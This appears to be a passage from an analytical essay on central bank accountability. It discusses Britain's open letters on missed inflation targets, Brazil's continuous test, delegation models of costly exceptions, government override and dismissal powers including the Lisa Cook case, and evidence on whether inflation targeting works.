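Until 2024, Brazil tested its inflation target once a year. If inflation over the calendar year was outside the band, the president of the central bank wrote to the finance minister in January to explain the miss. A decree of June 2024 replaced this with a continuous test from January 2025. The bank now officially misses its target once twelve-month inflation has been outside the band for six months in a row.

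The bank must then publish a letter and a note that explain the causes of the miss, the measures it is taking to bring inflation back inside the band, and how long it expects them to take. It must write again if inflation is not back by the date the bank gave, or if it wants to change the date or the measures.

The first breach under the new rule came in June 2025, the earliest possible date, after inflation had exceeded the band's 4.5% ceiling in each of the first six months of the year. Inflation in June was 5.35%. Gabriel Galípolo, the bank's president, wrote to the finance minister in July and attributed the miss to a strong economy, a weaker currency, high inflation expectations and higher food prices, among other things. He expected inflation to be back inside the band by the end of March 2026, and it returned in November 2025, about four months early.

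Galípolo gave a date for returning to the band, which is easier than returning to the 3% target, but people could still check whether he met it. A bank that has to write again when it misses its own deadline has a reason to choose a distant one, though a very distant deadline would be embarrassing. Bailey's "medium term" sets no date, so he can neither miss a deadline nor be embarrassed by a distant one.

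If Britain had the six-month rule with its present limits, Bailey would have written one letter in 2025 instead of three, and none so far in 2026. Each letter would probably attract more attention. But the Bank would not have to explain itself to the Chancellor until early 2027 at the earliest, even amid the largest energy shock for several years.

Other countries use different triggers. Iceland's central bank must give the government a public report when inflation is more than 1.5 percentage points from its target of 2.5%. In Thailand, the monetary policy committee writes to the finance minister if average inflation is outside the target range, either over the past twelve months or in the forecast for the next twelve. With a trigger based on a forecast, the committee has to explain itself while there is still time to change policy, but it also has a reason to forecast inflation just inside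 the range.

### What a costly exception can do

Delegation theory suggests that requiring a central bank to write a letter explaining a missed inflation target might influence the bank's decisions, provided that writing it is unpleasant enough. The letter cannot force the bank to do anything.

Suppose the principal in the earlier example, with a bias of 0.3 and a cap of 0.7, now lets the agent pass the cap, but doing so adds 1 to the agent's loss. In the highest ordinary state, θ = 1, the agent wants 1.3. Staying at the cap gives it a loss of 0.6² = 0.36. Moving to 1.3 would remove that loss but add 1, so the agent stays at the cap.

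In a rare state that the principal did not plan for, θ = 2, the agent wants 2.3. Staying at the cap would give it a loss of 1.6² = 2.56, so it takes 2.3 and accepts the loss of 1 for exceeding the cap. The principal wanted 2, so its loss from the action is only 0.3² = 0.09, compared with 1.3² = 1.69 under a rigid cap.

The principal doesn't have to observe the state for this to work. An agent that faces a penalty of 1 for passing the cap will do so only if the state is above 1.4, so passing the cap is evidence that something unusual has happened.

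Even a very unlikely state can matter a great deal. If θ = 2 has a probability of 2% and the ordinary states share the rest equally, the principal's average loss under the rigid cap is 0.087, hardly better than the 0.090 under full freedom. Raising the rigid cap to about 0.8, the best level in this case, reduces the loss only to 0.084. With the cap at 0.7 and the costly exception, the loss is 0.055. If the principal also bears the cost of 1 whenever the agent uses the exception, the average loss rises to 0.075, still lower than under any rigid cap.

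All of this depends on the size of the cost.

| Cost of passing the cap | Agent passes it in states above | Principal's average loss in ordinary states | Principal's loss at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.090 | 0.09 |
| 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.081 | 0.09 |
| 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.063 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.054 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.054 | 1.69 |

(The losses in the table are those from the action alone.) When the cost is near zero, the agent passes the cap whenever it likes, so the cap is useless to the principal. When the cost is 4, the agent obeys the cap even in the emergency. Any cost between 0.36 and 2.56 keeps the agent below the cap in ordinary states but lets it pass the cap in the rare emergency.

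Susanne Lohmann applied similar reasoning to central banks in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, the government appoints a conservative central banker, as Rogoff proposed, but can override the banker if it accepts a penalty. The best penalty is above zero but finite. When shocks are small, overriding isn't worth the penalty, so the banker acts independently. When shocks are large, the banker knows the government would override, and gives way just enough that it never does. This corrects the main weakness of Rogoff's proposal, its poor response to large supply shocks. Lohmann's penalty falls on the government, however, whereas an open letter burdens the bank.

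In *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2020), Halac and Yared let the principal check the true state at a cost. If that cost is low enough, the best rule is a cap with an escape clause. The agent chooses freely up to the cap, but to exceed it must ask the principal to check. The principal then permits the action that is right for the state it finds. In the worked example, this would remove the remaining loss of 0.09 at θ = 2, since the agent could no longer add its bias of 0.3. When the cost is higher, the best rule may call for checks only on intermediate actions.

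Amador and Bagwell, like Ambrus and Egorov, study penalties that are closer to a letter, because the agent bears a burden and nobody checks anything. The burden is wasteful, and Amador and Bagwell give conditions under which the principal does better with a plain cap than with one the agent can exceed by bearing the burden. In the example, the burden is worthwhile because the rare state lies so far above the ordinary ones. Ambrus and Egorov find that a principal is more likely to want such burdens when it cares more about the decision than the agent does.

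In all these models the agent decides to pass the limit, but a British governor owes a letter when inflation passes it, often because of energy prices or some other shock beyond the Bank's control. A governor can therefore owe a letter without having made any unusual decision, so the Chancellor learns much less from the fact that a letter is due than from a deliberate choice to pass the limit. Any evidence of good or bad judgment has to come from the letter's contents.

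### Whether writing a letter is costly

Explaining a miss takes little work. The letters of 2025 and 2026 are about four pages long, and the Bank's staff have already prepared most of the figures for its regular reports. Any serious burden must come from embarrassment or damage to a governor's career.

The first letter attracted a lot of attention, coming after a decade without one. But the government gave Mervyn King a second term less than a year later, and he wrote 13 more letters. Bailey has written about twenty. No governor has lost the job because of one. Repetition presumably makes the letters less embarrassing too, because a letter every three months is hardly news, particularly when other countries are also struggling with expensive energy.

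The Bank's behaviour does not suggest that it tries hard to avoid letters. In December 2025 it cut Bank Rate although inflation was 3.2%. None of the five letters since June 2025 accompanied a rate increase, and the increase in November 2026 came in a month when no letter was due. This is weak evidence, since a rise in Bank Rate takes a year or more to lower inflation and could not have prevented the next letter. Fear of letters might also influence the committee earlier, while inflation is still below 3%, and an outsider could not see that. Still, if letters were about as unwelcome to the Bank as the value of 1 in the worked example implies, one would expect some visible effort to avoid them. A value of around 0.04 seems more plausible.

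The government may want the consequences of a miss to be mild. HM Treasury describes the letters as a mechanism of transparency and accountability, not as a penalty. A severe penalty would push the Bank to bring inflation back to target quickly after every energy shock, whatever the effect on output, and the remit explicitly warns against this. Because the Bank only has to explain a miss, it can let inflation stay high for a while and defend that choice publicly. On this reading, the letter mainly protects the Bank's discretion. Reeves's reply fits this reading well, because her public support for the committee's independence will make it harder for her to blame the committee later.

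### Cheap talk and checkable reasons

If writing the letter is almost no burden to the Bank, the letter can constrain the Bank only through its contents. Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it places no burden on the sender and the receiver can't verify it. Jeremy Stein argues that a central bank tempted to mislead can credibly announce its plans only in vague terms. The letters fit this argument well, since "the medium term" is a very vague horizon.

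The war offers a more charitable explanation for the phrase, but only a partial one. In April 2026 nobody knew how long the war would last, and a date might have given a false impression of certainty. But Bailey had used the same words in the two letters before the war, when the Bank's forecasts already implied a rough date. In September 2025 he expected inflation to return "towards the 2% target next year", and in December he expected it to be close to 2% from April. Both statements were forecasts rather than commitments, and the formal promise in each letter was still for the medium term.

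Those forecasts are the best reply to the cheap-talk objection. Stein's argument applies to a bank's private intentions, which nobody can inspect, but everybody can see in October whether a forecast of services inflation for September was right. The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 have been reasonably accurate. In his September 2025 letter, Bailey forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0%, and it peaked at 3.8%. In his December letter, he forecast services inflation of 4.3% for March, and it was 4.5%.

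The record for 2021 is much worse. In September of that year, inflation of 3.2% prompted the letter in Bank of England (2021). The committee thought then that the pressure from global costs would be temporary. By the following July, inflation was above 10%. This was partly due to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which the committee could not have been expected to forecast, but inflation had already passed 5% before the invasion. Because the committee gave its reasons in writing, the public can at least separate its forecasting error from the effect of the invasion. If it had held rates without explanation, it could have claimed later that it had seen the danger and judged the risk worth taking.

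The letters, though, mostly let readers check how well the Bank forecasts. They give figures for the next two or three quarters, and interest rates work so slowly that the Bank has little influence on inflation in that time. The Bank can do something about its commitment to return inflation to 2%, but the letters give no date for that. If inflation is still at 3% two years later, a critic can't point to a missed deadline in the letter. Brazil's rule avoids this by requiring the central bank to state when it expects inflation to return to target, and to write again if that doesn't happen in time.

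Checking also needs somebody with a reason to do it. The Chancellor receives the letter and could ask in the next exchange how the last forecast turned out. Reeves did not ask in April, though the letter she received in December had contained a forecast of inflation near 2% from April. The war was an obvious excuse, but services inflation had also been higher than forecast, and she did not mention that either. Journalists and members of parliament can check instead, and Bailey sends a copy of each letter to the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee. But they would have most of the same material without the letters, because the Bank publishes its forecasts every quarter. The letter adds a short statement addressed to an elected minister, at a time the Bank does not choose.

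There seems to be no published estimate of how the letters affect markets or inflation expectations. One would be hard to produce, because the Bank publishes each letter with its interest rate decision and the minutes of the meeting, and an investor trading bonds that day may be reacting to any of them. Before 2013 the letters came out with the inflation figures, which caused the same difficulty. Comparing countries is no easier, because those that require letters also differ in their targets, bands and the shocks they have faced. Ehrmann and Grosse-Steffen compared types of target, but their results do not isolate the effect of having to explain a miss.

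Another British letter will probably appear in December 2026. Inflation was 3.6% in October, and the economist Martin Sartorius of the Confederation of British Industry expects it to pass 4% early next year, according to Xinhua's *Britain's CPI up 3.6 pct in October on higher transport costs* (2026). The Bank's forecast is higher. Bailey will have to explain how an interest rate of 4% is supposed to bring inflation down from about 5%, and the remit requires him to say how long the committee intends to take.

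## Accountability: who sets the goal, who judges and who can dismiss

The Chancellor who receives the Governor's open letters also sets the inflation target and chooses several of the people who vote on interest rates. Some governments can also overrule their central bank or dismiss its governor. These powers can constrain a central bank far more than a letter does, but a government that wants cheap borrowing before an election can use them to undo the commitment that made delegation worthwhile.

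### Who chooses the goal

In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished goal independence from operational independence, which they called instrument independence. A central bank has goal independence if it chooses its own goal, or if the law states the goal so vaguely that the bank has to define it. It has operational independence if it can set interest rates as it sees fit to reach the goal. Debelle and Fischer wanted central banks to have only operational independence. Elected politicians are entitled to decide how much inflation to aim for because that depends on what society wants, and the inflation bias arises only later, when somebody has to set interest rates.

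Britain adopted this division in 1997. *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, 2023) recounts that for the previous five years the government had set an inflation target and the Chancellor had decided interest rates after hearing the Governor's advice. Gordon Brown gave up the interest rate decision within days of becoming Chancellor, to remove the suspicion that "short-term party-political considerations" influenced it. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury must still define price stability at least once a year. John Healey, the present Chancellor, did so on 28 October 2026. *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC* (Financial News, 2026) reports that he kept the target at 2%, and that it applies at all times and to inflation below 2% as well as above it.

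A Chancellor can change the goal by writing a different letter. Brown did this in 2003, when he replaced a target of 2.5% on one price index with 2% on another. Reeves (2024), in *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee*, recognised "a value in continuity" but promised to consider any case for a change on its merits. A government that found 2% too painful could therefore ask for 3%. According to the financial site London South East, Bailey argued against this at a House of Lords hearing in 2026 because the public has to believe "that the target is for real". The government seems to agree. In March 2026 a Treasury minister, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England* (2026), ruled out any plan to change the committee's remit.

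The British division of responsibility is less clear-cut than the one Debelle and Fischer described. The government sets the target but leaves λ, the weight on output, to the Monetary Policy Committee. Choosing that weight means deciding how many jobs to risk for lower inflation, which is also a question about what society wants, so the committee has some goal independence. The remit gives the Chancellor one opportunity to object, when replying to an open letter, because the reply is supposed to confirm whether the committee has struck an appropriate balance.

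Governments can more easily pressure an agent that has no numerical goal. A Chancellor who asked the Monetary Policy Committee, which has a 2% inflation target, for cheaper mortgages would cause a scandal. On the day he confirmed that target, Healey also wrote to the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system. Financial stability has no measure as simple as 2% inflation. HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) asks the committee to finish its reforms of bank capital rules "as quickly as possible" and to improve access to home ownership without endangering stability.

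### Votes, hearings and reviews

The mildest way to hold a central bank to account is to publish how each member voted. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has nine members, five from the Bank and four from outside, and each has one vote. A Treasury official attends but cannot vote. The votes are more than a formality, since colleagues outvoted Mervyn King several times while he was Governor.

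Members also explain their votes in yearly reports to the House of Commons Treasury Committee. Megan Greene (2026), an external member, recalls voting to hold Bank Rate at 4.5% in March 2025. She attributed the economy's weakness mainly to a fall in what it could supply, which a rate cut does not raise. Her report makes it easier to distinguish her reading of the economy from λ, the weight she puts on output relative to inflation. Taylor (2026) writes in his *Report to the Treasury Select Committee* that slack built up in the labour market between September 2025 and February 2026, a claim that later data can support or contradict.

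Hearings allow politicians to ask follow-up questions, which they cannot do with a report. The Treasury Committee also questions new appointees. It has no veto, and in 2000 Brown appointed the economist Christopher Allsopp to the Monetary Policy Committee against its advice. But in 2017 Charlotte Hogg, a new deputy governor, resigned on the day the Treasury Committee published a report questioning her professional competence. She had failed to declare that her brother held a senior job at Barclays, which the Bank of England regulates. The committee had found that this broke the Bank's rules, which is much easier to establish than a bad judgment about interest rates.

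An outside review can examine a committee's work in more depth than a hearing can. In 2014 Kevin Warsh, now chairman of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the transparency of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee. On his advice, the Bank began to release the minutes with each decision and to publish transcripts of the final policy meetings after eight years. Warsh wanted the earlier, more exploratory discussions to stay private, because people may stop thinking aloud if they know outsiders will read their words.

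Ben Bernanke carried out a larger review in 2024, after the surge in British inflation. He found that the committee had forecast about as well as other central banks and private British forecasters, which suggests that the failure of 2021 was more a shared error than a specifically British one. He still made 12 recommendations. He wanted the Bank to replace outdated software, study its past forecasting errors regularly and publish scenarios showing what it would do if the economy took a different path. The Bank accepted all 12. According to Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026), the Bank published its first report evaluating its forecasts in January 2026, almost two years after the review.

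The Bank's governing board, the Court, commissioned Bernanke's review and set its terms of reference. He examined how the Bank forecasts and explains its decisions, but did not judge whether particular decisions were wrong. OMFIF's *High time to reassess the Bank of England's independence* (2025) calls the findings largely technical and argues for a full public inquiry into how Britain managed inflation from 2021 to 2023. An inquiry would be harder for the Bank to steer, but it would also invite judgment by hindsight, since it is now clear that the inflation of 2021 did not fade by itself.

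### The powers to appoint and to overrule

The government cannot tell the committee how to vote, but it can choose the members. The Chancellor appoints the four external members directly, for three-year terms. The Governor serves a single eight-year term, which outlasts a parliament and removes any reason to please a minister in the hope of reappointment. These terms delay a government that wants to change who sits on the committee, but do not stop it. Ian Tucker (2026), in *‘Captured by crypto’*, reports fears about what a government led by Nigel Farage, whose party's biggest donor has a stake in the cryptocurrency industry that the Bank helps to regulate, might do. A member of the House of Lords has called for new powers to stop a government from seizing influence at the top of the Bank.

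An override is a more direct tool that lets the government set aside the central bank's decision or goal in circumstances set out in law.

| Country | Who can override, and when | What the government must do in public | Used so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (1998 Act) | The Treasury, after consulting the Governor, in "extreme economic circumstances" | Win approval from both Houses of Parliament within 28 days; the order lapses after three months | No |
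| Canada (since 1967) | The finance minister, with cabinet approval, after consulting the governor | Publish a specific written directive that covers a stated period | No |
| Australia (1959 Act) | The government, if the Treasurer and the bank's board cannot agree | Put its own reasons and the board's objections before Parliament | No |
| New Zealand (1989 Act) | The government, which could replace price stability with another goal for up to a year | Publish the order and put it before Parliament | No |

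The Canadian government's power to issue directives to the central bank came out of a public dispute. In 1961 the governor, James Coyne, kept money tighter than the government wanted, and ministers introduced a bill to declare his post vacant. The Senate rejected it, and Coyne resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the understanding that the government could overrule the bank, but only openly. Canadians generally expect that a governor who received a directive would resign, so using the power would cause a political crisis as well as an awkward announcement.

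In Australia, a review in 2023 recommended abolishing the power. Parliament instead kept it for emergencies.

This empty record doesn't show whether override powers matter. They may have no effect, or central banks may quietly give way before governments use them. In Susanne Lohmann's model, the government never overrides because the banker gives way first. The publicity requirements resemble the model's penalty for overriding.

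### New Zealand's agreement with one governor

The British Act allows the Bank to remove its Governor, with the Chancellor's consent, for long absence, bankruptcy or being unable or unfit to do the job. It does not list missing the target as a reason. City AM's *It's time to revisit Bank of England independence* proposes adding it, so that the Governor or other committee members could lose their jobs over large or lasting misses. But luck causes many misses. Under each of the three governors since 2003, inflation has spent more than a year at a stretch outside the limits that trigger a letter. A rule that dismissed the Governor after such a stretch would have removed all three, including Mark Carney, whose long miss was due in good part to cheap oil.

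New Zealand came closer than any other country to making a governor's job depend on inflation. Under its Reserve Bank Act of 1989, the finance minister and the governor signed a public Policy Targets Agreement, which stated the inflation target for the governor's term. The governor alone decided monetary policy, so could not shift responsibility to a committee. The bank's outside directors monitored the governor's performance, and the minister could have the governor removed for performing inadequately in meeting the targets.

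Carl Walsh showed in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995) that the ideal arrangement of this kind is a penalty on the central banker that rises by the same amount for every percentage point of inflation. This removes the inflation bias completely without distorting the response to supply shocks, which Rogoff's conservative banker cannot do.

The earlier examples can be combined to show why. Suppose that people would like output to be three points above its natural level, and that a shock of s points may push output down. Surprise inflation raises output point for point. With a penalty of c per point of inflation, the bank minimises

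½π² + ½[3 + s − (π − πᵉ)]² + cπ,

which leads it to choose

π = (3 + s + πᵉ − c)/2.

A penalty of c = 3 lowers the inflation the public expects from 3% to zero, and actual inflation from 3 + s/2 to s/2. The penalty cancels the temptation of 3 whatever the shock, but it doesn't change the s/2 term, so the bank still lets half of any shock become inflation.

| Arrangement | Inflation without a shock | Inflation with a shock of four points | Output lost to the shock |
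|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 3% | 5% | 2 points |
| Conservative banker, who minds inflation three times as much | 1% | 2% | 3 points |
| Inflation fixed at zero | 0% | 0% | 4 points |
| Penalty of 3 per point of inflation | 0% | 2% | 2 points |

The government needs to observe inflation but not the shock, and the banker uses private information about the shock exactly as the public would wish. But the government does have to know how strong the temptation is and find a penalty that the banker minds by the right amount. The contract is also harsh on the banker, who incurs a penalty of 6 for responding correctly to the four-point shock.

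Lars Svensson pointed out in 1997 that a government could get the same result with a target alone. Telling the bank in this example to aim for −3% gives it the same incentive to lower inflation as a penalty of 3 per point, so it would deliver zero inflation on average. But it would miss its official target every year, and a minister would probably struggle to explain that this was intended.

The New Zealand Act only loosely resembled Walsh's contract. Dismissal is all or nothing, so a governor safely inside the target range lost nothing by letting inflation rise half a point, and one already certain to be dismissed had no further reason for restraint. Near the edge of the range, the risk of dismissal did rise with inflation, so the Act worked somewhat like Walsh's penalty there. The agreements also excused misses caused by events such as tax changes, natural disasters and swings in import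 prices, and the minister had to judge whether an excuse applied. Officials had considered linking the governor's pay to inflation, which would have been closer to the theory. They reportedly dropped the idea because a bonus for the governor would look bad while unemployment was rising.

Bennett McCallum, another economist, raised the more basic objection that the government would have to enforce Walsh's contract, even though it benefits from the boom that surprise inflation brings. It is unclear why politicians who cannot keep a promise of low inflation would keep a promise to punish a central banker for high inflation.

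New Zealand's first agreement, signed in 1990 with the governor, Don Brash, required inflation of 0–2% by the end of 1992. A new government postponed the deadline by a year, but Brash met the target early. The arrangement was tested in 1995 and 1996, when underlying inflation, the measure used to judge him, rose a few tenths of a point above 2%. The directors examined the breaches and did not recommend dismissal, and Brash stayed. After the 1996 election, the new coalition widened the target range. Brash began another term in 1998 and left in 2002 to enter politics.

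The outcome fits McCallum's objection, but a sensible minister would have made the same decision anyway. The misses were small, inflation had come down from double digits in the 1980s, and firing the governor over 0.3 points would have been absurd. The threat of dismissal may still have influenced Brash before the misses. Mishkin thought that the narrow target range and short horizon led the bank to move interest rates and the exchange rate too sharply to keep inflation within it. If so, the penalty did affect the bank's behaviour, and some of the effect was harmful.

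Svensson reviewed the arrangement for the government in 2001 and recommended that a committee take over from the single governor. New Zealand made the change in 2019 and replaced the agreement with a remit that the minister sets. A committee is less likely to follow one person's mistaken view, but holding any one person responsible for its decisions is harder.

### What political pressure does to inflation

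Politicians can influence a central bank without dismissing anyone. Thomas Drechsel, an economist at the University of Maryland, used presidential archives to count personal contacts between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had about 160, while Bill Clinton had six. Most contacts are innocent, so the count alone does not measure pressure. To separate pressure from ordinary conversation in the rest of the data, Drechsel used Nixon's well-documented campaign to get the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, to loosen monetary policy before the 1972 election.

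He estimates that six months of pressure at half the level Nixon applied eventually raises the price level by roughly 7 or 8%, without noticeably raising output. This is an especially bad form of the inflation bias, since the president does not even get the boom. The estimate depends heavily on one president and one chairman, at a time when other forces were also raising prices, but it supports Weise's political explanation of 1970s inflation.

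Turkey shows what can happen when a president needs no one's agreement to dismiss the central bank governor. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, gained direct control over the governor's appointment in 2018. He dismissed governors in 2019, 2020 and 2021. The third, Naci Ağbal, had raised the main interest rate from 17% to 19% two days before his dismissal. His successor cut it to 14% by the end of 2021 and to 8.5% by early 2023. Inflation was about 16% when Ağbal left, and it peaked above 85% in October 2022.

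Expensive energy and a strong dollar hurt many countries in 2022, but hardly any had inflation close to Turkey's. The main cause was surely the rate cuts and the collapse of the currency that followed. Turkey had an official inflation target of 5% throughout. After the 2023 election, Erdoğan appointed new officials, who raised the interest rate to 50% within a year. The rate had to go that high largely because they had to convince people again that they would control inflation, as Volcker had to in the United States.

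### Removing a Federal Reserve governor

American law gives the Fed's seven governors staggered 14-year terms to protect them from this sort of pressure. The president may remove them only "for cause", as the US Supreme Court set out in its opinion on the case of Lisa Cook, one of the governors. No president had tried to remove a governor until August 2025, when Donald Trump announced that he was firing Cook, whose term runs to 2038. A federal housing official had accused her of committing mortgage fraud in the period before she joined the Fed. She denies the accusation and sued to challenge her dismissal.

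The Court ruled on 29 June 2026, by five votes to four, that Cook could stay in office while the case continues. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* lists three holdings: that courts may review a president's reasons for removing a governor, that Cook had not received the notice and opportunity for a hearing that the law requires, and that the for-cause protection is constitutional.

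The same day, the justices decided that presidents may fire the heads of other independent agencies at will, whatever Congress has written into law. Fortune (2026) notes that this overturned a 91-year-old precedent and left the Fed as the exception. Congress can therefore no longer give most other agencies the protection that Fed governors have.

The ruling on Cook was provisional. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government had not shown it was "likely to prevail", as quoted by the National Constitution Center. None of the three holdings settles whether an allegation about a mortgage Cook took out before joining the Fed counts as cause. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means* (2026) warned that she could face further attempts to remove her. CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board* reported in August that the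 White House had told her Trump was considering firing her. In October he set up a committee to investigate her and ordered a hearing at the White House for 5 November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026).

Cook's lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased" (PBS News, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, 2026). The hearing is now due on 14 December (Talking Points Memo, *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*, 2026). Her lawyer says she is not legally obliged to appear and will not unless the administration changes the arrangements (CBS News, *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*). She was still a governor in early December.

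A list of permitted reasons for dismissal protects a central banker only if somebody other than the government checks whether the reason is real. Trump had been demanding lower interest rates. Disagreement about rates is not cause for dismissal, so a president in that position has a motive to look for something that is. Federal prosecutors also investigated Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, over the cost of renovating its headquarters, and dropped the matter in April 2026 without charging him. Even an unsuccessful attempt at dismissal may influence other governors, who can see that voting against the president's wishes might bring them legal fees and publicity.

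### Whether unelected officials should decide

The more a government protects central bankers from politicians, the more important it is to explain why they should have so much power. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed a set of tests in *Unelected Power* (2018). Tucker argues that legislators should give power to officials they cannot easily remove only if the legislators can state a goal clearly enough to monitor, the public's views about that goal are fairly settled, and elected politicians would have trouble sticking to it themselves. Legislators should also have good reason to think the officials' tools will work. The officials should not make major choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses, and they should publish the principles that will guide their remaining discretion.

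Setting a short-term interest rate to meet an inflation target passes most of these tests. It fails the last test in Britain, where the committee has never published a λ or a rule for choosing one. The test about gains and losses is harder to apply, because every change in interest rates helps either borrowers or savers, though these effects partly even out over the years.

Quantitative easing, in which the central bank creates money to buy bonds, is more troublesome. It raises the prices of assets, which richer people mostly own. It also exposes taxpayers to losses, which they must cover under a contract called the Deed of Indemnity. The Bank's balance sheet grew from about 5% of GDP to about 50% by late 2021, according to the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee. The government has never published the deed, despite the committee's repeated requests. When officials can create a large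 liability for taxpayers, they are making something close to a budget decision.

The same Lords report, published in November 2023, contains the best-known British criticism of the present arrangements. The committee wanted to keep independence but thought that a "democratic deficit" had emerged. Ministers cannot challenge the Bank's decisions without weakening its independence, so Parliament has to challenge them, but its scrutiny had not grown along with the Bank's responsibilities. The committee recommended that Parliament review the Bank's remit, performance and operations every five years. It also asked the Treasury to shorten the list of matters, such as climate change, that the Bank must consider, because each addition involves the Bank further in the government's wider agenda.

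The committee was worried about public confidence. Before the pandemic, people satisfied with how the Bank set interest rates outnumbered the dissatisfied by about 30 percentage points. By August 2023, the dissatisfied were ahead by 21 points, the worst result in the survey's history. This is evidence that people disliked inflation and higher mortgage payments, but not that they wanted more parliamentary oversight. A review every five years might not make the Bank much more popular if prices were still rising fast.

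Bailey (2024), in *Economic Affairs Committee report*, welcomed the finding that independence had strengthened economic confidence. When the Lords debated the report in May, the committee's chairman defended its proposals as very reasonable steps, and the minister who replied stressed the government's commitment to operational independence (Parallel Parliament, *Bank of England (Economic Affairs Committee Report) Debate*, 2024). One committee member wanted to go further, because he thought it neither sensible nor necessary to keep decisions on interest rates so far apart from those on taxes and spending. He recalled that Bank and Treasury officials had held regular working meetings in the 1990s.

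In evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, the economist David Aikman gave a reason for keeping the Treasury out of the Bank of England's operations. He asked the committee to imagine the Treasury in charge of them in September 2022, when the government's tax cuts caused a sell-off of government bonds and the Bank stepped in to buy some. Because the Bank was independent, it could present the purchases as a brief measure to protect financial stability. If the Treasury had ordered them, investors might have concluded that the government was printing money to pay for its tax cuts.

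The House of Commons Treasury Committee opened an inquiry on 24 September with *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026). The committee is asking whether the Bank has exceeded its remit or is too independent of the government, and whether the government or Parliament has undermined that independence. It is also asking whether appointments have the right safeguards, and whether high public debt and quantitative easing have changed the case for an independent bank. Public debt matters here because it increases b, the gain from surprise inflation in Barro and Gordon's model.

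In evidence published on 2 December, the Bank argued for preserving "the essential principles" of the framework while improving how it works. According to Financial News, it told the committee that a yearly remit is unusual. In many other countries, the central bank sets the target itself or agrees it with the government, and reviews take place perhaps every five years. The Bank also called the open letter relatively uncommon, and accepted that ministers and Parliament must decide on any changes.

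The Bank has a point about the remit, though an agent that describes its own constraints as unusual deserves some scepticism. A yearly letter gives the government a chance each year to press for something, as Healey did with the Financial Policy Committee, and one year's results are weak evidence of whether the goal was right. Canada's government and central bank renew their joint target every five years, after research and public consultation. If Britain did the same, then just before the government set each new target, Parliament could hold the review that the Lords committee wanted.

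## What the record shows about inflation targeting

British inflation has averaged about 2.5% a year since the Bank of England gained control of interest rates in 1997, compared with 7.3% between 1967 and 1997. This difference alone proves little, because the earlier period includes the oil shocks and policy mistakes of the 1970s.

*Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (Ball and Sheridan, 2004) gives averages for shorter periods. British inflation had already fallen to an average of 5.5% between 1985 and 1992. From 1993 to 2001 it averaged 2.4% and varied little, so most of the improvement came before the Bank was independent. In the United States, which had no target, average inflation fell from 3.7% to 2.5% over roughly the same years. Crediting the regime with Britain's low inflation would require knowing what would have happened without it, and the nearest substitute is the experience of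 countries with other regimes.

### Targets and regression to the mean

Ball and Sheridan compared seven rich countries that adopted inflation targets in the 1990s with thirteen that did not.

| Average inflation | From 1985 until targeting began | After targeting began (to 1998–2001) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven targeters | 5.8% | 1.9% | 4.0 points |
| Thirteen others | 3.7% | 1.9% | 1.8 points |

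Inflation fell by 2.2 percentage points more in the targeting countries, but it also started 2.1 points higher there. An unusually high figure is often partly due to temporary causes, so the next one tends to be lower whatever anyone does, a pattern called regression to the mean. Ball and Sheridan illustrate it with baseball players who respond to a bad season by sleeping next to their bats. Their batting will probably improve because some of the bad season was bad luck, but a careless observer will think that sleeping next to the bats helped.

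Ball and Sheridan therefore compared targeters with other countries that had the same starting inflation. Across the twenty countries, each extra point of starting inflation was associated with an extra fall of 0.78 points, with or without a target. The targeters started 2.1 points higher, which accounts for about 1.65 points (2.1 × 0.78) of the 2.2-point difference. That leaves an effect of about 0.55 points, which could easily be due to chance. New Zealand and Portugal both began with average inflation above 10%. It fell by 8.3 points in New Zealand, which had a target, and by 7.1 points in Portugal, which did not.

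The same method showed no clear benefit for the stability of inflation, for output growth or for long-term interest rates. Ball and Sheridan found no harm either, and thought targets might still prove useful later.

Mishkin, in *The Inflation-Targeting Debate*, disputed the conclusion that something other than inflation targeting caused the improvement. Countries choose whether to adopt a target, and those with high inflation had the strongest reason to do so. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the target from the effect of starting with high inflation. Mark Gertler had suggested that high-inflation countries adopted targets to bring inflation down, and that the targets helped them do it. Hyvonen had found that inflation regressed to the mean in the 1990s but not as a general rule. If so, something about policy probably changed in the 1990s, and inflation targeting may have been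 part of that change.

These objections weaken Ball and Sheridan's conclusion but do not establish the opposite one. Mishkin acknowledged that research had not yet dealt properly with self-selection, and said that he and Klaus Schmidt-Hebbel were planning a study that would. He also accepted that targeters had done no better than the United States or Germany. In his view, what matters is a strong nominal anchor, a commitment that keeps inflation stable in the long run. Germany had built one with its targets for money growth, and the United States had relied on Alan Greenspan's reputation.

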